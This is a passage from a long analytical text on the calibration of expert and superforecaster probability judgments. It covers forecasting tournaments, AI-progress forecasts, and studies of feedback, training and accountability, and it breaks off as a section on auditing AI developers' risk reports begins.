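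A formula can push such forecasts towards 0 or 1:

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

Here *f* is the original forecast, *t* is the corrected one, and *a* controls the strength of the correction. Mandel and Barnes got the best calibration with *a* = 2.2, which turns 0.75 into 0.92 and 0.25 into 0.08. The typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. When they rounded the corrected forecasts to the nearest number on the division's scale, the gap was 4.6 points.

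They chose the value of *a* and measured the improvement on the same forecasts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. The rounding also turns every 0.9 into 1 and every 0.1 into 0. This barely affects the average calibration, but under the logarithmic score a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 receives an infinite penalty. The rule would be unsuitable for a safety regulator, who needs to know about a 10% chance of disaster.

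Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. If the regulator applied it to E4's 0.3, that number would fall to 0.13, and the utility's estimated yearly chance of a serious attack would fall from 0.6% to 0.27%. But most of the experts in Cooke's panels were overconfident, and correcting for that would move numbers in the opposite direction. If policymakers already adjust for an agency's excessive caution, a corrected forecast will mislead them unless someone tells them about the change.

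### Why few agencies do this

Mandel and Barnes give several reasons why intelligence agencies seldom track accuracy. Analysts rarely use numbers, and many don't want to. Checking forecasts against outcomes takes a lot of time, and agencies don't routinely do it. Until recently, researchers had offered them little clear guidance on measuring the quality of judgments. Some people in the agencies may also fear what the scores would show.

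The fear is understandable, because even an agency as good as the Canadian division would have about 90 forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, and critics could quote them for years. The effort required seems a weaker excuse, since Barnes began tracking outcomes himself, as quality control in a division of 15 analysts.

Agencies mostly check how analysts work instead of scoring their accuracy. Mandel's example of this "process accountability" is Directive 203. Such rules can catch a careless argument, but an analyst can follow all of them and still be wrong most of the time.

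### The tournament that found superforecasters

The best evidence that accuracy lasts comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament begun in 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five research teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose office or a country would leave the euro by a certain date. Each team had to submit a combined probability for each question every day, and IARPA used the Brier score to measure its accuracy once the question resolved. The tournament covered about 500 questions over four years.

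The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Its leaders, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to conditions such as working alone or in a team, with or without training. After the first year, they took the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together.

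In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' results in one year and the next. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone. The project gave superforecasters capable teammates and a title to live up to, which may account for some of this stability, so the 70% probably overstates how well an individual's skill lasts without such help. The result is still hard to explain without real differences between people.

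Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert judgment in safety analysis, list the explanations that Mellers and her colleagues offered for superforecasters' accuracy: general intelligence and a willingness to change one's mind, skill with probabilities, motivation, and more discussion with other forecasters. All four fit the data. Rae and Alexander add that superforecasters may have known more about politics and current affairs, the subjects of the questions. That knowledge might not help them forecast AI, though good habits of thought might.

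### A tournament about human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested superforecasters on a much harder subject in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions ranged from near-term technology to human extinction.

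By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
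| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results are far from independent, since they all came from the same general improvement in language models. It's safer to treat them as close to one surprise, which the experts considered about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, that ratio would be about 65 for all four together.

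Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on all of these questions, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

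The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a significant difference. A sample of the educated public did far worse than both, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked badly for AI benchmarks, so its good overall result shows how much an average score depends on the mix of questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat assuming no change, but none that they beat extending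 the trend.

### What a correlation of zero can show

The institute also found that the most accurate participants did not differ systematically from the others in their views about catastrophe. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result means that nobody can use the tournament to claim that the participants with the best records think the danger is small, or that it's large. It also suggests that weighting participants by their short-run scores wouldn't have changed the group's estimate of long-run risk very much.

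The institute compared accuracy with beliefs about long-run risk, because nobody can yet measure accuracy on long-run risk. The comparison therefore does not show that skill fails to carry over to long-run questions. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%, accurate forecasters all give estimates between 4% and 6%, and inaccurate ones give estimates from 1% to 9%, with as many too high as too low. The correlation between accuracy and the estimate would be zero, even though skill had carried over very well. Detecting this would require comparing the spread of estimates in each group, and even a narrow spread could mean only that good forecasters share a mistake.

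A weak correlation could also have gone undetected. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Scores from 38 questions are noisy too, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. For example, if only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14.

The questions may also have failed to separate people with different views of the danger. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If an optimist and a pessimist both expect the same benchmark score in 2025, the result isn't evidence for either view. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried to fix this by asking 22 people who disagreed about AI to find near-term questions that would change their minds. The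 "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030, so there is little to score yet.

The next large group of XPT questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%, so the answer will be more informative about these two groups than most earlier ones were. But the institute will still be comparing eight-year forecasts with beliefs about the end of the century.

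### Forecasts of AI since 2022

In another early surprise, AI matched the team of virologists in the institute's 2025 study of biological risk years before most forecasters had expected. This suggests they underestimated how fast AI was improving, but no outcome has tested their forecast that epidemic risk would be higher if AI reached that level.

In a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute regularly questions the same group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, company staff, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

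The panel began in the summer of 2025, and AI has already reached some of the levels its members were asked about. The table draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the paper by Murphy and colleagues, and Todd's review of forecasts. Todd is on the panel.

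| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
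| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours; median superforecaster: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | Median expert: 60% | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

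Some of these misses are smaller than they look. The 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro comes from a model solving five of 15 problems. Todd gives 53% for the same benchmark at the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems, which shows again why a question should name its source. If the Millennium Prize solution holds up, an expert who gave 60% will get a Brier penalty of only 0.16. That expert will have clearly misjudged the pace but will lose little for it because of how the question was worded. Todd, who gave a similar event a 7% chance by December 2027, will score much worse.

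Scoring results this early also introduces a bias. A question about reaching some level by 2030 can resolve in 2026 only if progress is fast. If progress is slow, it stays open until the deadline. The first questions to resolve will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, even if they turn out to have been too optimistic about just as many others. A fair score has to include every question that was due by the same date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that comes closer to this. The median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two others, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues use to estimate the risk of cyberattacks.

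*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that the platform's forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. In the laboratory trial of novices described earlier, forecasters expected about five times as many people to succeed with language models as actually did. A judge might therefore be good at predicting test scores but poor at predicting what people can do with the models, and a risk estimate depends on both. If the regulator scored E4 only on benchmark forecasts, it would learn little about how well E4 judges what happens inside a utility's network.

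Over the past few years, forecasters' scores on AI have largely depended on how fast they expected AI to improve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts because most others were much too slow. These scores are evidence about who understood the trend, but much weaker evidence about who is right on other matters, such as whether people will be able to control very capable systems. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would also have scored well.

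LEAP should eventually provide better evidence, because the institute can link each person's scores to their later views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this could show which experts update best on new evidence. So far, 264 experts and superforecasters have twice predicted how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with nine months between answers. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it closer to the experts'. This may be a sensible response to having underestimated AI, but we can't judge whether they moved far enough until the outcomes are known.

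The wording of one of the panel's questions also caused a problem. So that the answers could be scored, the question asked what the panel itself would later conclude about AI progress, but the institute at first reported them as the probability of the progress itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a careful person would answer the two questions differently, because the panel might judge wrongly. It recommends asking people directly how likely the progress is, and using separate questions for scoring. The institute corrected the report but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

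AI systems are now building track records too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems did about as well as the superforecasters' median on a standard set of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. It is also unclear how far superforecasters' accuracy extends beyond the questions they have been tested on. Testing an AI forecaster on thousands of ordinary questions would establish its accuracy on those questions much faster than testing a person would, but it wouldn't provide any outcomes for scoring forecasts about the year 2100.

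More data helps reveal where forecasts go wrong. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration on average therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the most important questions.

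### When expert judgment deserves extra weight

Rae and Alexander's argument predates these AI results but helps to explain them. They note that "expert" can mean a person with qualifications and status, or one who makes especially accurate forecasts. Risk analysts usually choose people for their status and then treat their estimates as accurate.

According to Rae and Alexander, an expert could have a real advantage by having information that others lack, understanding the causes at work, or being unusually good at extrapolating from the past. Information and extrapolation help when history is a good guide. Knowledge of causes can help even in a new situation, but only if those causes are well understood. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold, and a climate scientist can estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. These skills don't help anyone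 predict how governments will respond to climate change.

People also learn to judge well when they make similar judgments repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Rae and Alexander cite a study in which insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at judging the risk of death, even though they saw figures on that risk at work. People who judge the risk of major accidents have far less to learn from.

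The Canadian analysts had many of these advantages. They had secret reports and deep knowledge of their regions, their forecasts mostly concerned the next year, and their managers questioned them. ACE gave its forecasters hundreds of questions and frequent scores. Someone estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction has none of these advantages, because there are no earlier cases, the causes are in dispute, and nobody will get feedback in time to improve.

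Some later evidence goes against Rae and Alexander's claim that experts' small advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until after the forecast. In the XPT, both experts and superforecasters did far better than the public on such questions. The public may have made less effort, and Rae and Alexander warn that differences in age or education can explain such gaps. But a gap of 1.82 standard deviations is large, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from their review that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's. The XPT does support their finding that simply combining many forecasts improves accuracy.

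They conclude that expert judgment may deserve special standing for "well understood local causal mechanisms", but that analysts shouldn't use it to measure the risk of rare disasters. They accept that some people may be better at forecasting such risks, but say that only past performance could identify them, and rare disasters don't provide enough of it. Tetlock and two colleagues made a similar point in 2022, writing that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

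By this standard, E4's estimate of 0.3 deserves more trust than most estimates about AI. E4 has worked for eleven years on how groups get from an office network into a control network, which is a local, technical problem, and the exercise on the replica can provide feedback. The estimate is weaker where it depends on Model M, which E4 knows much less about and which newer models will soon replace. A good record from the exercise would be a reason to trust E4's estimate for the next utility, but it would give little reason to trust E4's estimate of extinction risk.

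Rae and Alexander would prefer experts to describe risks and the evidence for them more, and to quantify them less. Their advice goes too far for the utility, because the regulator has a numerical limit to apply and can test the parts of the estimate. It makes more sense where testing is impossible. For example, some safety standards set failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate. Rae and Alexander argue that when an expert says a system meets such a rate, the expert is in practice endorsing its design and the process that produced it, even if the expert states the judgment as a probability. A developer's verdict that its model poses a very low risk of catastrophe is probably best read the same way.

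## Whether being scored improves calibration

Suppose the regulator scores E4's panel on every exercise for five years, and the panel's estimates become better calibrated. The experts may have learned from their scores, or taken more care because they knew someone would check. The regulator may also have replaced the weakest experts, or an analyst may have begun adjusting everyone's numbers for a known bias. Either of these last two changes would improve the estimates even if no expert got better at judging.

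The difference affects what the regulator can expect next, and each explanation needs its own kind of evidence.

| Explanation | What to expect | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: scores teach judges about their errors | The benefit may outlast the scoring | Give feedback to some judges, chosen at random, and test everyone later on new questions |
| Care: judges work harder because someone will check | The benefit covers only what gets checked | Tell some judges, chosen at random, that they will be scored, but show them no scores until the end |
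| Selection: better judges replace worse ones | The panel improves, but its members don't | Choose judges on one set of questions and score them on another |
| Correction: an analyst adjusts for a known bias | The benefit lasts while the bias stays the same | Work out the adjustment from old forecasts and apply it to new ones |

Forecasters in a tournament with scores and rankings can learn from their results and also have a motive to work hard, so either learning or effort could explain an improvement in calibration. Few studies separate these explanations cleanly.

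### What feedback teaches

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, Murphy and Winkler found that the forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Researchers have found similarly good calibration among expert bridge players and racetrack bettors. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that all these people make similar judgments again and again and get clear feedback on them.

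The good calibration of weather forecasters and bettors suggests that being scored helps, but nobody withheld results from a randomly chosen group of forecasters for comparison. Weather forecasters also have good data and computer models. Bettors who judge badly lose money and may quit, so selection could explain part of the good calibration among bettors.

In an experiment reported in *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. The participants learned a lot, almost all of it from the first round of feedback. Their improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

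The type of feedback matters too. E4 would learn more from hearing that 18 of the 40 events put at 0.3 have happened than from hearing each outcome separately. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback alone with three kinds of performance feedback, over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. Feedback about calibration improved people's calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high.

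Stone and Opel (2000) found in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that performance feedback reduced overconfidence, but they treat discrimination as a separate skill that may need different training. E4 could learn from scores to say 0.4 instead of 0.3 without learning which utilities are easier to break into.

A more recent experiment raises doubts about what calibration training teaches. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course that included repeated tests with feedback. In the researchers' own tests, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about the populations of large cities. For 20 other populations, they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure.

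The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and much better after it. But they were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other, even though both tasks were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered people's confidence and did not help them judge when confidence was justified.

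Most analysts took the second test within a few days, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting effects. It also had no control group, but a simple practice effect would not easily explain why performance improved on one task and worsened on the other. The course materials covered overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and a more balanced course might do better.

### Why AI risk supplies so little feedback

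Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made 200 judgments before their first feedback. If someone is 75% sure on average but right only 65% of the time, the ten-point gap is easy to see over 200 independent answers, because chance typically moves the share of correct ones by about three percentage points. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolved 38 questions in its first three years or so, about 13 a year. At that rate, it would take about 15 years to collect 200 outcomes. Over a single year's 13 answers, chance typically moves the share by about 13 points, which is enough to hide the gap.

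Slow feedback is also easier to explain away. Tetlock has documented that experts take credit for judgments that look wise afterwards and make excuses for their failures. Learning the outcome can even make people more overconfident if they come to believe they knew the answer all along. A dated record of the original answer guards against that, but it can't provide feedback while the outcome is unknown.

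Forecasters can also draw the wrong lesson from a single outcome. In 2011, forecasters in the Good Judgment Project estimated the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of that year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the past frequency, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, so someone judging only by this question might have given up a good method.

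*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a mathematical reason to want feedback between judgments. It shows that people who learn each outcome before making the next judgment should always expect to be well calibrated. If they make a set of similar judgments without feedback, they should expect this only if they think the events are independent.

Suppose 20 utilities use the same controllers. E4 thinks there is a 30% chance that Model M can operate them, in which case every team will succeed, and that otherwise none will. If E4 forecasts all 20 exercises at once, the honest forecast is 30% for each. But the share of successes will be either 0% or 100%, so E4 is certain to look badly calibrated. If the exercises take place one at a time, E4 can forecast 30% for the first and then, depending on its result, 0% or 100% for the other 19.

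Many AI forecasts depend on how fast the same few models improve. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced, though they still thought earlier findings of widespread overconfidence were sound.

The regulator could get faster feedback from easier questions, such as what next month's benchmark scores will be. But the analysts' gains did not carry over between two kinds of question about city populations, so it would be optimistic to expect gains in predicting benchmark scores to carry over to predicting break-ins. Practice on replica networks, with the results of each exercise returned before the next, would be slower but much closer to E4's real task.

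### What an hour of training does

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to short online training modules that taught them to look for past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other biases. Mellers and colleagues report that 45 minutes of this training improved calibration in each of the first two years, though the evidence was only just statistically significant. The evidence that it improved discrimination was much stronger.

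*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the comparison for all four years. Each year, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 12% better than untrained forecasters', with roughly 100 to 200 people in each group. These figures include only people who answered more than 30 questions in the year, so they may not apply to those who lost interest.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examines overconfidence using almost 500,000 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. The table shows how sure people were of the outcome they thought most likely, and how often they were right.

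| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence. Even the untrained group was quite well calibrated, but every group received scores and could see rankings. Without an unscored group, the comparison can measure the effect of adding training to scoring but not the effect of scoring itself.

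Moore and colleagues found that calibration improved between the start and end of each tournament year, but forecasters with one, two and three years of experience were about equally well calibrated. If being scored kept improving calibration, the more experienced forecasters should have been better calibrated. Chang and colleagues likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from having taken part before. Forecasters who updated their answers more often were more accurate, but this may be partly because later forecasts could use more recent news.

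National security officials start out much less well calibrated. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and officials answered with a probability. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

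Friedman then gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short explanation at the start of the survey and gave 643 others none. Those 689 read that earlier groups had been badly overconfident, saw a graph of this, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. They spent an average of two minutes reading. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other group.

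This is strong evidence that the warning had an effect, but the trained officials were still less accurate on average than someone who always said 50%. About 91% of their improvement came from being less certain. They also took the survey right after reading the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have remembered it a month later. Friedman calls for repeated surveys to find out which kinds of training have lasting effects.

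The officials learned from other people's scores rather than their own. This could be useful for AI risk, because a new panel has no track record but its organisers can show it how similar panels did. They should first check that the earlier panels erred in the same direction, since a warning about overconfidence would make underconfident experts' calibration worse.

### Whether people try harder when someone will check

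The effects of accountability depend on whom people must answer to, what they must answer for, and under what rules. In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people who are accountable for accuracy tend to process information more carefully and update their beliefs better. They also listed cases in which accountability made no difference or did harm.

In the laboratory studies where accountability reduced bias, people typically had to justify their judgments to an audience whose views they didn't know, so they couldn't tell it what it wanted to hear. According to E4's record, E4 did not know the regulator's limit, which gives some of the same protection, but E4 surely knew that the utility wanted to pass.

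Karger and colleagues' June 2021 experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of taking more care. People who competed for accuracy prizes forecast more accurately than those whose prizes were drawn at random, and they couldn't have learned from the outcomes, which nobody knew until after the forecasts were made. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than calibration, and a prize is a different motive from having to explain a mistake to a manager.

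The largest experiment on accountability took place in the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be evaluated for ten months on accuracy alone, on the quality of their process alone, or on both equally. The process score depended partly on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and partly on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.

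The Brier scores below are for each group's average forecast. They use the 0-to-2 scale, on which always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The last column covers people who worked alone.

| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings of a rationale that changed the reader's forecast | Forecasters who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% | 86% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% | 82% |
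| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% | 78% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy made the best forecasts, and their lead over those held accountable for process generally grew with time. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answered for process stuck to the guidelines, while those who answered for accuracy were free to experiment. A simpler possibility is that some of the lead came from learning from scores. The people who answered for accuracy saw their accuracy scores about three times a month, while those who answered only for process learned the outcomes but got no breakdown of their Brier scores until the end of the season.

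The one clear advantage of accountability for process was that the written reasons were more persuasive. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the reasons. An organisation that wants its experts to learn from one another should ask for reasons as well as accuracy. But the expert with the most persuasive reasons may not have the most accurate estimate.

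In a separate comparison, a group that was not held accountable scored 0.411, far worse than the 0.282 scored by a group held accountable for accuracy. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were poorly matched. The group without accountability had also received no training or feedback, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to people trying harder.

None of these scores separates calibration from discrimination, so the experiment supports only the claim that accountability improves overall accuracy. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that involved a lot of chance or were politically charged, and sometimes made it worse. Many questions about AI risk have both features, so accountability may not help with them.

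### How experts protect themselves

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the score is what the expert cares about. Suppose that E4 believes the chance is 0.3, but that E4's managers mind a missed attack five times as much as a false alarm. If they weight the squared errors accordingly, a judge who believes *q* will minimise the expected blame by stating

*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

where *w* is how many times worse a missed attack is. With *w* = 5, E4 should say 0.68, and the utility fails the regulator's test. If the managers instead mind false alarms five times as much, E4 should say 0.08, and the utility passes easily. In both cases E4 believes exactly the same thing.

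In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics attack intelligence agencies for whichever kind of error they made last, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They argue that this encourages symbolic reforms, and that the opposing political parties should agree in advance on how to measure accuracy. A utility and its regulator could likewise agree on the scoring rule before the exercise starts.

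Some experts hedge when they might be blamed for being wrong. Kelly and Mandel note that analysts may express less certainty than they feel for this reason. Mandel and Barnes suspected that the Canadian analysts did this too, but nobody had randomly assigned the pressure, and the most important forecasts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Vague wording protects experts from a bad score more fully if the scorer drops judgments that can't be scored, because those judgments then carry no penalty. Counting each one as 50%, as Mandel and Barnes did in one check, reduces that protection.

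Experts can also protect themselves by agreeing with others. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes makes people conform to the views of those they answer to. An expert who errs along with everyone else is also hard to blame. The Good Judgment Project tested a related risk by showing some people who worked alone what others had forecast. Mellers and colleagues had worried that this would lead to "mindless" herding, but these forecasters were more accurate than people who weren't shown others' forecasts. Seeing others' forecasts may therefore help an individual, though it could still make a panel's members repeat one another's mistakes.

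The simplest way for experts to protect themselves from being scored is not to take part. US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted scoring, according to research that Friedman cites. Yet in most of his survey groups, more than 90% of the officials took part. The military colleges ran the survey as part of their courses, and each participant got individual feedback. Among Chang and colleagues' volunteers, people scored only on accuracy were also the most likely to stay. Scoring in itself evidently doesn't drive people away, although these volunteers weren't risking their jobs.

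Experts may also skip the questions they find hard. In the tournament, people working alone who skipped a question received the median score of their group, so they had reason to answer only if they expected to beat the median. That rule is reasonable for a contest but bad for a risk panel, which needs to hear from experts who are unsure. The regulator should instead require every expert to answer and let them state how uncertain they are.

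### Choosing judges and correcting their numbers

Selection works only if differences between judges last. The year-to-year correlation in the Good Judgment Project suggests they do. The 60 forecasters the project chose after the first year were also much better calibrated in the second year than trained people in ordinary teams. But they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so some of their advantage may come from extra effort.

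Selecting forecasters for accuracy differs somewhat from selecting them for calibration, because much of the superforecasters' advantage was in discrimination. In Cooke's panels, weighting experts by performance even produced slightly worse calibration than weighting them equally on questions held out for testing. A regulator who wants well-calibrated experts should therefore look at the calibration component of their scores separately.

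Correction requires only that a bias stays the same, but the direction of the bias differs between groups. Suppose E4 gives an event a probability of 0.1. Among Friedman's officials, statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, so an analyst who assumed E4 had the same bias would raise the number to 0.32. The Canadian analysts' correction would lower it to 0.008. Depending on which group E4 resembles, the utility's yearly chance of a serious attack would then be 0.64% or 0.016%, a fortyfold difference.

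Friedman's officials gave quick answers to a survey, while the Canadian analysts wrote reports that their managers reviewed. E4's considered estimate may be closer to the Canadian case, but the energy firms and AI companies that employ such experts have their own pressures.

Training can also make a correction out of date. If a course has already taught E4 to be less certain, a correction based on E4's older forecasts will repeat that adjustment. The log should show when each expert received training or feedback, so that the analyst can re-estimate the correction from later forecasts.

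Researchers can measure one bias without waiting for outcomes. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People apparently found it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false.

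The organisers of an AI panel could ask half of the experts how likely a team is to succeed and the other half how likely it is to fail. If the average answers added up to 110%, the wording would be inflating the estimates. A total of 100% would not show that the estimates were right, but the organisers could run this check without waiting for the outcome, even on questions about 2100.

### What scoring can do for an AI panel

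The feedback, training and accountability experiments above all used questions about general knowledge, world politics or national security, so whether their results apply to AI risk is a matter of judgment. A direct test would show randomly chosen members of an AI forecasting panel their own calibration and withhold it from the others until later. If AI forecasters varied as much as those in Moore and colleagues' data, the test would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 points. Only 264 experts and superforecasters in total have answered LEAP's repeated question about the importance of AI.

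Learning is the best supported of the four explanations for improved calibration, because several randomised experiments found that feedback or short training reduced overconfidence. But people mostly learned to be less sure, and they learned it quickly, so further years of scores added little. There is decent evidence that care improves accuracy, but not that it improves calibration. Correction can work as well as training when the bias is known, but the bias in AI risk estimates usually isn't known.

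The best reason to keep scoring experts after the first round of feedback is to select the more accurate ones, since lasting differences in accuracy take many outcomes to detect. For E4, that suggests one thorough round of practice forecasts with calibration feedback before the real elicitation, then a record of every later forecast that resolves. The practice might make E4 less overconfident within a week, but it might take years of recorded outcomes to tell whether the regulator should prefer E4 to E9.

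## Auditing an AI developer's risk report

The regulator set up E4's panel and holds its records. In a *risk report*, an AI developer argues how much risk its own models pose, and the developer has picked the judges, written the questions and summarised the answers. An outside auditor has to work backwards from the published conclusion. Seven steps cover most of the job:

1. List the conclusions. Note which models each one covers and what the developer will do because of it.
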